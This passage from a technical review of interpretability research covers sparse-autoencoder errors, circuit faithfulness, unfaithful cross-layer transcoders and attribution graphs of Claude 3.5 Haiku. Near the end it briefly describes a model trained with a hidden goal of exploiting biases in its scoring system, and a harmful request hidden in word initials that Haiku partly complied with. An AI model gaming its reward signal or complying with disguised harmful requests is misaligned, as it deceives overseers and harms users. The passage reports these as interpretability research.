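The difference probably comes from what each SAE has to reconstruct. An SAE on an MLP output covers one layer's contribution, so whatever it misses is lost only from that contribution. The residual stream carries everything the network has computed so far, and removing the SAE errors from it at every layer blocks any information the dictionaries don't capture.

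These errors can be large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested residual-stream SAEs from the same public collection on six other tasks. The SAEs left 6 percent of the variance unexplained in Gemma's first layer but 53 percent in layer 22.

The latents are necessary too. Ablating only a few nodes of a circuit eliminated the model's performance on agreement, even with every error left in place. The behaviour therefore can't be divided into a share for the latents and a share for the errors. If an output were the product of two numbers, setting either to zero would remove all of it, so each would seem to account for 100 percent.

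### A circuit that works half the time

In 2025, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues looked more closely at the residual-stream errors in Gemma-2-2B. They describe their results, reported in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, as preliminary and partial. They first repeated the faithfulness test on sentences with relative clauses and confirmed that removing these errors lowers faithfulness far more than removing the other errors. They then checked how much the faithfulness score varied from prompt to prompt.

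Faithfulness is $m(C)$ divided by $m(M)$, after subtracting $m(\varnothing)$, the value with every node ablated, from both. Marks and colleagues average all three over the dataset before dividing. Kutsyk and colleagues instead calculated a score for each prompt and averaged the scores. This can go badly wrong when the full model is unsure of the verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose that $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 for three prompts:

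| Prompt | Full model, $m(M)$ | Circuit, $m(C)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit works | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Circuit fails | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Model unsure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The three scores average 1.33, which suggests a perfect circuit or better. Averaging before dividing gives 6.6/12.2, or 0.54, because it gives little weight to the prompt on which the model is unsure. Neither number shows that the circuit works on one of the two clear prompts and fails on the other.

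For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, the average score was 0.833, but many scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1. Kutsyk and colleagues then kept only the prompts on which $m(M)$ was above 4, meaning that the model gave the right verb form at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts, and the average fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half, so hardly any scored near the average.

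These numbers do not show that the scores Marks and colleagues reported were too high, because Kutsyk and colleagues selected nodes by attribution patching instead of integrated gradients. Averaging before dividing also protects the original scores from most of the outliers, though not from a split between success and failure.

A split like this could arise if the model handles different sentences in different ways. Marks and colleagues found such a case when they automatically grouped texts by Pythia's internal activity. One group contained places where the next word was "to", and its circuit combined two mechanisms. One predicts "to" directly after words such as "excited", and the other after an object, as in "asked us to". A single circuit for both could score well on average and still describe either one poorly.

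### Ablating the errors and restoring latents

Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors were unfinished versions of a latent for plural subjects in layer 18. If so, removing the errors should not reduce faithfulness as long as that latent keeps its usual value. They replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored some of the later latents to their values from the normal run.

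Restoring a single latent was not enough, but restoring about 25 in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring only latents in layers 16 and 17 had little effect. Much of the errors' influence on the verb therefore seems to pass through a fairly small group of latents.

This finding concerns where the result of a computation ends up, not how the network computes it. The restored values come from a run in which all the errors were intact, so copying those values in supplies the finished result regardless of what the errors did to produce it. Kutsyk and colleagues point out that restoring performance cannot prove their hypothesis, because other effects of the errors may bypass the restored latents, although a failure to restore it would have refuted the hypothesis.

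Removing the errors from a few neighbouring layers at a time made little difference in the first half of the network, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. In the early and middle layers, removing eight layers of errors did more damage than removing latents with a larger total estimated effect. The comparison is noisy, partly because other parts of a network can compensate for an ablation.

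The replacement value also mattered, in a way that is hard to explain. When Kutsyk and colleagues set the errors to zero instead of their averages, restoring latents worked better, and restoring 100 latents from layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.0. But when they removed errors from a few layers without restoring anything, setting the errors to zero did more damage than using their averages. A number such as 0.13 therefore applies to only one kind of ablation.

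### What the errors might contain

Kutsyk and colleagues favour an explanation called cross-layer superposition, in which the network builds up a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer doesn't learn the unfinished pieces because they do not yet correspond to a property of the text. If this is right, supplying the finished latents should restore performance completely, but with averaged errors and about 25 latents, the restoration was incomplete. A crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several layers with one set of latents, should also find the pieces. That prediction is still open, because the crosscoders they trained had many latents that never activated and did not reconstruct the activations well enough to use.

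A simpler explanation is that the SAEs missed some ordinary features. If so, restoring later latents should help only partly, because the missed features could still affect the verb by other routes. Better dictionaries should also find those features. Kutsyk and colleagues doubt this explanation because about 12 SAEs in a row would have to miss the same features in a very common task. But SAEs trained with the same loss can easily miss the same features, as they did for the subject in the names task.

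Kutsyk and colleagues also noticed that the errors in successive layers are strongly connected to each other and only weakly to the latents. This does not favour either explanation, because if two neighbouring SAEs both lack a feature, the residual stream carries it from one layer's error into the next.

The drop to 0.13 is evidence against another possibility, that the errors hold older, cruder mechanisms left over from early in training. If they did, removing the errors should do only modest harm, because the newer mechanism would still work.

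A reader of the study suggested a fourth possibility, that the errors contain nothing about the verb and removing them only gives later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Engels and colleagues divided the error into a part that a linear map can predict and a part that it cannot, which could be used to test this. Adding back the linear part should restore most of the performance if missed features are responsible, whereas adding back the nonlinear part should do so if the problem is just unfamiliar activations. Kutsyk and colleagues had not run this test, but they had found that copying an error from the other prompt in a pair makes the other verb form more likely, so the errors must contain something about the subject. The reader agreed that this weakens the suggestion but thought that both effects could be present.

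### Do prompts share a circuit?

A researcher who presents a circuit for a task usually implies that the model uses roughly the same parts on every prompt and that those parts are at least somewhat specific to the task. Faithfulness doesn't measure either property. Li and Subramani tested both in a study first released in May 2026. Their six tasks were the names task, two-digit addition, logic expressions and three sets of multiple-choice questions, so they did not test agreement.

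For each prompt, they took the 10 percent of units with the largest estimated effects as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse, their measure of consistency, is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the losses in accuracy. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages were:

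| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 234 | Over 90% | None |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent mainly because they contain the same few large parts for every task. Latents are much more specific, but a typical prompt's circuit shares only about a sixth of its latents with the task's circuit. Reuse was highest for addition, at 41 percent, and was only 2 to 5 percent for the logic expressions and two sets of science questions. Task circuits made of latents were about as specific as those made of neurons but needed only a tenth as many units.

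The circuits are also only partly specific to their tasks. On the four tasks where the circuits mattered, ablating the task's own latents removed 55 to 100 percent of the accuracy, but ablating another task's latents removed 26 to 31 percent.

In the names task, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents that most prompts shared, and the model still chose the right name every time. When they instead ablated each prompt's own most important latents, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. They held the errors at their normal values throughout, so the second result also shows that the errors alone could not produce the answer.

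Reuse could be low even if the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt. As with the character counts, the dictionary may have separate latents for separate values, here Mary and Mike. Li and Subramani tried SAEs with four times as many latents on three tasks, and reuse did not rise on any of them.

Agreement should be an easier case because its main variable has only two values. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shared over 85 percent of their latents in both models. This is good evidence that the models treat the two structures alike. But both circuits are averages over many prompts, so the overlap doesn't show that the models use most of these latents for any one sentence.

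The circuit researchers find also depends on how they estimate effects. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which uses a different rule to pass influence back through the network. Across five models, the circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 would mean identical circuits. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

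### Using an incomplete circuit

The best argument for sparse feature circuits is that they can be useful without being complete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set, it predicted gender with 87 percent accuracy and profession with only 62 percent. They inspected the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes words like "husband" in biographies of women. Accuracy rose to 89 percent on profession and fell to 54 percent, close to chance, on gender. Ablating random latents had almost no effect.

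On Gemma, the same procedure removed nearly all of the gender bias but also lowered the classifier's accuracy on profession to 76 percent. Retraining its last step on the original biased data raised accuracy to 95 percent, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. Some information about gender may well have remained in the errors, but tests on the balanced biographies show that the classifiers no longer relied on it much. Without such a test set, a researcher who had removed every gender-related latent could not have known whether the errors still biased the classifier.

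## Small networks with a known algorithm: substitutes that compute the answer differently

Error nodes mark where a dictionary fails to reproduce a network's activations. But a transcoder can reproduce the network's outputs exactly and still compute them through different steps, and the graph won't show the difference. Nobody knows the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers have studied this problem in networks small enough that the whole algorithm can be written down.

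### A latent for one repeated input

Olah's absolute-value network treats each of its inputs separately:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

One neuron handles positive values of $x_i$ and another handles negative ones. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns latents that match these neurons almost exactly.

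Olah then made 5 percent of the training examples identical. In the repeated point $p$, the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. Its contribution has the form

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The original network has no such unit and processes $p$ like any other input, through three separate neurons. If the network had memorised $p$, as language models probably do with some texts, the latent would be correct, but here the latent reflects only the transcoder's training data.

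The sparsity penalty explains why the special latent forms. A faithful transcoder needs three active latents on $p$, and the special latent replaces them with one. If $p$ makes up 5 percent of the data, this lowers the average number of active latents per example by 0.1. The three ordinary latents must be inactive on $p$ for this to work, and Olah found that their encoders had rotated to make them inactive, which resembles absorption. When Olah varied both the repetition and the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether the special latent appeared.

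For example, we can choose the transcoder's weights by hand so that the special latent is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and the ordinary latent for $x_1$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.6x_2-0.6x_3)$, with similar latents for $x_2$ and $x_3$. On $p$, the special latent is 1, the ordinary ones are off, and the output (1, 1, 1) is correct. If the third input drops to 0.9, the network outputs (1, 1, 0.9), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because its only active latent writes to all three outputs.

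### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a ReLU or JumpReLU transcoder, it is a sum over the active latents,

$$J_{\text{TC}}=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}d_i\,e_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is a latent's decoder direction and $e_i$ its encoder direction. With the weights above, the Jacobians at $p$ for the first three inputs and outputs are

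$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs at $p$ agree, but in the transcoder each output depends on all three inputs.

Olah therefore added a penalty for the sum of squared differences between the two Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$, which is 6 in this example. Computing the full Jacobian of a large layer would take too much compute, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. Derivative matching is older than transcoders. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks to match a target function's derivatives as well as its values, also using random vectors to avoid computing full Jacobians. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018)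 matched derivatives to train one network to imitate another.

In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the special latent, but the ordinary latents for the three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah also describes how training can get around such a penalty by using a latent with large weights and a very negative bias. This latent can strongly affect the Jacobian while being barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty. A tanh penalty, which levels off as activations grow and so comes closer to counting active latents, helped significantly.

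For a language model, a transcoder that matches the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, and each neuron also helps represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles. The weak components are by-products of superposition, so a transcoder that reproduced them would be modelling interference.

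This makes scores on real models hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Latents that closely copy single neurons accounted for nearly all of this, and the remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Olah's argument allows for some shortfall but does not specify the size. The measure also covers only very small changes to the input, and the paper did not test larger interventions.

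*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on a model whose true units are known, and transcoders did better. The average cosine similarity between learned and true output directions was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for SAEs. The paper argues that a transcoder cannot learn convenient but unfaithful directions because it has to reproduce a layer's behaviour across all the layer's usual inputs. The repeated point is a counterexample, because there the unfaithful solution fits the usual inputs well.

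### Two steps rewritten as one

A per-layer transcoder can depart from the network's computation only within a single layer, but a cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its latents also write to later layers. Anthropic chose this design so that a feature persisting through many layers appears only once in the graph. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had already warned that such a causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

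Lange and three colleagues built a network in which the difference is easy to see. They described it in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which they first released in February 2026 and later presented at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The network has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

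$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),&f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),&h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).\end{aligned}$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. If $b$ is true and $a$ is false, $f$ is 1. When the two are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$, so the sum of all four is the number of XORs that are true. The second layer has one neuron,

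$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer in the cross-layer one. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. In the per-layer transcoder, the second layer's latents read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although the original inputs were still available in the residual stream. These latents were active only when the answer was true. This matches the network's two steps.

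With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder had no active latents in the second layer. It used eight latents in the first layer as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and they wrote the final answer directly. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false. They removed the matching intermediate values and cancelled any contribution toward "true".

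A graph made from this transcoder would have edges from the inputs to the answer and none from the XORs to the answer. It would also imply that the second layer does nothing. But in the real network, removing the second layer's neuron or cutting the connection between the two layers removes the answer.

Cutting that connection also distinguishes this case from one where a cross-layer latent would be appropriate. In cross-layer superposition, the feature should remain after the cut because the later layers don't depend on the earlier layers' output. The XOR network's second layer does depend on the first, because it uses the XORs to compute something new.

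### Why the shortcut is cheap

Ameisen and colleagues train cross-layer transcoders with the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\bigr),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the vectors that latent $i$ writes to different layers into one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring the tanh, the latent costs $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate latents would cost $N$. For 25 layers, that is 5 instead of 25. A TopK transcoder has no such penalty, so writing to additional layers costs nothing.

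The XOR network shows how this favours a lookup table. A faithful dictionary has five latents, one for each neuron. The simplest lookup table has 12, one for each input on which at least one XOR is true. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is active only when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and it can write to $e$, $g$ and $i$ at once, with a penalty of $\sqrt{3}$. The table leaves out the tanh and the rescaling of activations that the researchers used in training.

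| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, faithful | Cost | Active latents, lookup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No XOR true | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One XOR true | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both XORs true | 25% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The lookup table needs more than twice as many latents, but the penalty applies only to active ones. This partly answers the objection that one-step shortcuts should require too many latents to be worthwhile. The objection is stronger for larger problems. With ten XORs instead of two, 1,024 combinations of inputs would make the answer true, and each would need its own latent. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for many of a language model's computations.

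### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in language models too, their early layers should have disproportionately many active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 latents per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in otherwise the same way had similar numbers in every layer, so the activations themselves do not explain the difference.

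They also drew attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total rose steadily through the network with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Other groups had trained both kinds, so the transcoders may also differ in ways unrelated to the design.

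Both results fit the shortcut hypothesis, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder could show some of the same pattern. If a feature forms in the first layer and persists to the last, a single early latent should represent it, and the graph should show that latent affecting later layers. The researchers call both results indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found another sign in public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in its own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful, but a feature that several layers build together might not match any single neuron either. They call this part of their study preliminary.

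### A memorised software licence

The two designs can give opposite explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT License, which accompanies much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" after "and/or" with almost complete confidence. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model recalls the word from memory alone or also uses its general knowledge of English.

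In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce "sell". One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs in general. It receives input from the earlier verbs in the list, while some direct connections from words specific to the licence seem to supply the memorised part. On this account, the model produces "sell" using its ordinary grammar, with a small correction for this text.

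The cross-layer graph also has latents for forms of "sell" and one that is active at every comma in the list. But these connect mostly to latents in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. According to this graph, the model has simply memorised the sequence.

The researchers tested the present-tense latents on 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and 20 control prompts. The latents were active at the expected places in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. Steering against them at modest strength changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence, the same steering moved predictions toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

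These tests show that the latents are not specific to the MIT License and that their directions influence verb forms. If the model uses them as an intermediate step, the cross-layer graph omits a real part of the computation. But steering can change a verb's form even if the model does not normally use that direction to predict "sell". The researchers admit that the per-layer account could be wrong. The model may use a lookup table here, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is faithful and the per-layer one shows an intermediate step that the model does not use. The workshop version also calls the evidence from real models preliminary.

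In a later discussion, Lange mentioned that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences. This is hard to reconcile with the shortcut hypothesis, because memorised sequences should be the easiest cases for a lookup table. The researchers could not explain the failure.

### Does a shortcut matter if the answer is right?

One reader of the study replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the XOR network on values other than 1 and −1. The simple lookup table above fails such a test. If $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network computes $e=2$ and $g=h=0$, so $i=1$. The table gives 0 because none of the lookup latents that write to $i$ is active, whereas a per-layer dictionary that copies the five neurons also gives 1.

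Lange liked the suggestion but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions on new inputs. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Researchers could tell them apart by intervening on their intermediate steps, but not by testing their answers. They need to know those steps to determine whether a model works through a maths problem or recalls the answer.

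Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the XOR task and asked whether it matters which circuit the transcoder shows. Lange answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original uses two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one latent. Lange replied that the loss function encourages such omissions and that the group was working on more cases.

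The main argument for cross-layer transcoders is that they leave less unexplained. In a joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations compared many designs by replacement score, a measure of how much of a graph's influence passes through latents instead of error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher, even with the same number of parameters, although per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". This score cannot detect the fault in the XOR network, because the cross-layer transcoder makes no errors there and would score perfectly.

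### Attempted remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising option is to change the penalty so that it sums the lengths of a latent's vectors for the different layers. The penalty for a latent that writes to $N$ layers would then be about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had used this kind of penalty for their 2024 crosscoders, but noted that the joined version gives a better balance between reconstruction and the total number of active latents.

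The only reported test for this purpose is informal. Hansen, who trained cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, tried the summed penalty and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made the penalty harder to calibrate. The tanh may partly explain why the distribution changed so little. If $c\,a_i=1$, a latent that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1)=0.76$, so four separate latents have a total penalty of 3.05. One latent that writes such a vector to each of four layers has a penalty of $\tanh(2)=0.96$ under the joined version and $\tanh(4)=1.00$ under the summed one. Under both versions, this shortcut is penalized about a third as much as the four separate latents.

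Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, such as five. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce training compute, but a latent could still skip steps within its window. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had tried similar windows in crosscoders. Performance changed gradually as the window grew, and no window size clearly gave the best balance between performance and compute. They did not measure faithfulness.

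Training the substitute to match the whole model's predictions has not solved the problem either. In the joint report, training a substitute made of per-layer transcoders this way reduced the difference between its predictions and GPT-2's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

A more radical option is to replace the latents. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed imitating each MLP with a set of matrices, of which only a few are active at a time:

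$$f(x)=\sum_t\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x.$$

The factor $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active. Unlike a latent, which always writes in the same direction, a transform can write in different directions for different inputs. In an 18-layer test model, the Jacobians of mixtures of transforms matched the original layer's substantially better than those of transcoders at the same L0. Transcoders also seemed to become less faithful as they grew, while the mixtures were more stable.

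One reason is that each active latent adds only one term to a transcoder's Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions of its input. A single transform can respond to changes in hundreds of directions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures also reconstructed a layer better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

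Each mixture imitates one layer, so it cannot skip later layers as the cross-layer transcoder did in the XOR network. However, the transforms are harder to use in a graph, because describing what one does to its input is harder than describing when it is active, such as on Spanish text, which is usually easy. In the first attribution graphs that Lindsey, Chen and colleagues made with them, many edges passed through transforms that were active on words like "is" and had no clear role in the computation.

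## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku: what the graphs leave out

For the XOR network, researchers could check a transcoder's steps against a known algorithm, but they can't do this for a commercial language model. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues published attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested many of the graphs' steps by intervening on the model itself, and they described prompts on which the graphs explained little or nothing.

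### From transcoder to graph

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents, about 235 of which are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent, and such errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller research model with 18 layers, using tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. When they replaced every MLP's output with a transcoder's output, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the cases.

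The graph for a prompt therefore includes the errors. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to a latent $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier latent (or 1 for a token embedding or an error), and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Each term is an edge of the graph. A latent with incoming edges of 4, 2 and −1 has an input of 5. One backward pass from $t$ gives all of $t$'s incoming edges.

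Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along all possible paths is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This usually removes nine out of ten nodes.

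Researchers then group similar latents by hand and draw a simple diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that mark a prompt as a maths problem. The published scores apply to the graphs, not to the diagrams most readers see.

### Completeness and replacement

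Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents instead of errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming edges that comes from latents or token embeddings, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is based on whole paths to the output, and is the share of their influence that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node.

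Suppose a graph is a single chain in which each node gets 80 percent of its input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is $0.8^3=0.51$ for three steps and $0.8^5=0.33$ for five, because each step adds another error.

For an example prompt in the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The per-layer transcoders explained each step almost as well, so the large gap in the replacement score probably comes from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. For those lengths, the chain calculation gives $0.80^{2.3}=0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}=0.40$, close to the reported scores.

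Merging steps therefore raises the replacement score, even when the network takes those steps separately, as in the XOR example. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge another possible case. In the per-layer graph for an analogy about capitals, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this.

### Mechanisms that passed intervention tests

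Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to form hypotheses and then changed groups of latents in Haiku. They chose the groups and their labels before measuring the effects. These are some of the mechanisms that passed:

| Task | Mechanism in the graph | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of the state containing Dallas | Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin | Replace "Texas" latents with "California" ones | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |
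| Write the second line of a rhyming couplet | Haiku selects possible rhymes before starting the line | Insert a different planned word in 25 poems | The line ends with that word in 70 percent of cases |
| Give the opposite of "small" in three languages | The languages share latents for "opposite" and for size | Replace "opposite" latents with "synonym" ones | Haiku gives a synonym in the right language |
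| Choose a question for a pregnant patient | Symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia, which suggests vision problems | Suppress "pre-eclampsia" latents | Haiku asks about appetite, which fits its second diagnosis |
| Name the sport an invented person plays | Latents for known names suppress "can't answer" latents | Activate "known answer" latents | Haiku makes up a sport |

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also studies a model with a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scores its answers. One bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing latents related to these biases reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

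The Texas test comes closest to an interchange intervention, because the researchers replaced one value with another and the answer changed to match. But many of the edits used activations far outside the normal range. To turn opposites into synonyms, for example, the researchers had to set the "synonym" latents to six times their usual activation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strengths are necessary because the latents capture only part of each mechanism. The edits are therefore evidence that these groups of latents influence the answer as expected, but they don't show that each group is the whole variable.

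Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is also automatic. Suppose a graph shows that latent A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because the edge between them comes from the weights through which A affects B. Only the later effects on C and on the word test the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

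Contrary to prediction, activating the latents for unknown names did not make Haiku refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. The published cases were selected from the successes. The graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Open replications

Other groups soon reimplemented the method for open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, and used it to repeat the Texas test on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the "Texas" latents by −4 and set the "California" latents to ten times their original activation. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 percent to 9 percent, and the probability of "Sacramento" was 30 percent after the change. In a second test,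 suppressing latents for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English.

These results show that similar mechanisms appear in another model with separately trained transcoders. They are a weaker check on the method, because the library uses the same procedure as the original graphs and two of its four developers worked on those graphs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate implementation. The company Goodfire also used its own implementation to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

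According to the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings and had the same gaps. In many graphs, error nodes block the important paths. Each graph also describes a single run of the model, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but showing how it adds numbers in general takes further work.

### Why the model looked there

Because attention is frozen, a graph shows what information the heads copy between tokens but not why they read those tokens. This matters little when the reason is obvious, but on some prompts it is the main thing to explain.

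Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model selected that word over the others in the text. The same gap appears when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with three dates for the end of the Second World War. The graph connects the letter B in the question to the answer "B" but leaves out how the model determined that option B was correct.

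A graph computed with attention frozen can even predict the wrong effect of an intervention. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues hid a harmful request in the first letters of several words. Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence. When they turned off latents for "new sentence" and kept attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused more directly, but when they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying.

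In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. A head scores each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. If a dictionary describes both activations, $x_q$ and $x_k$, the score splits into contributions from pairs of latents:

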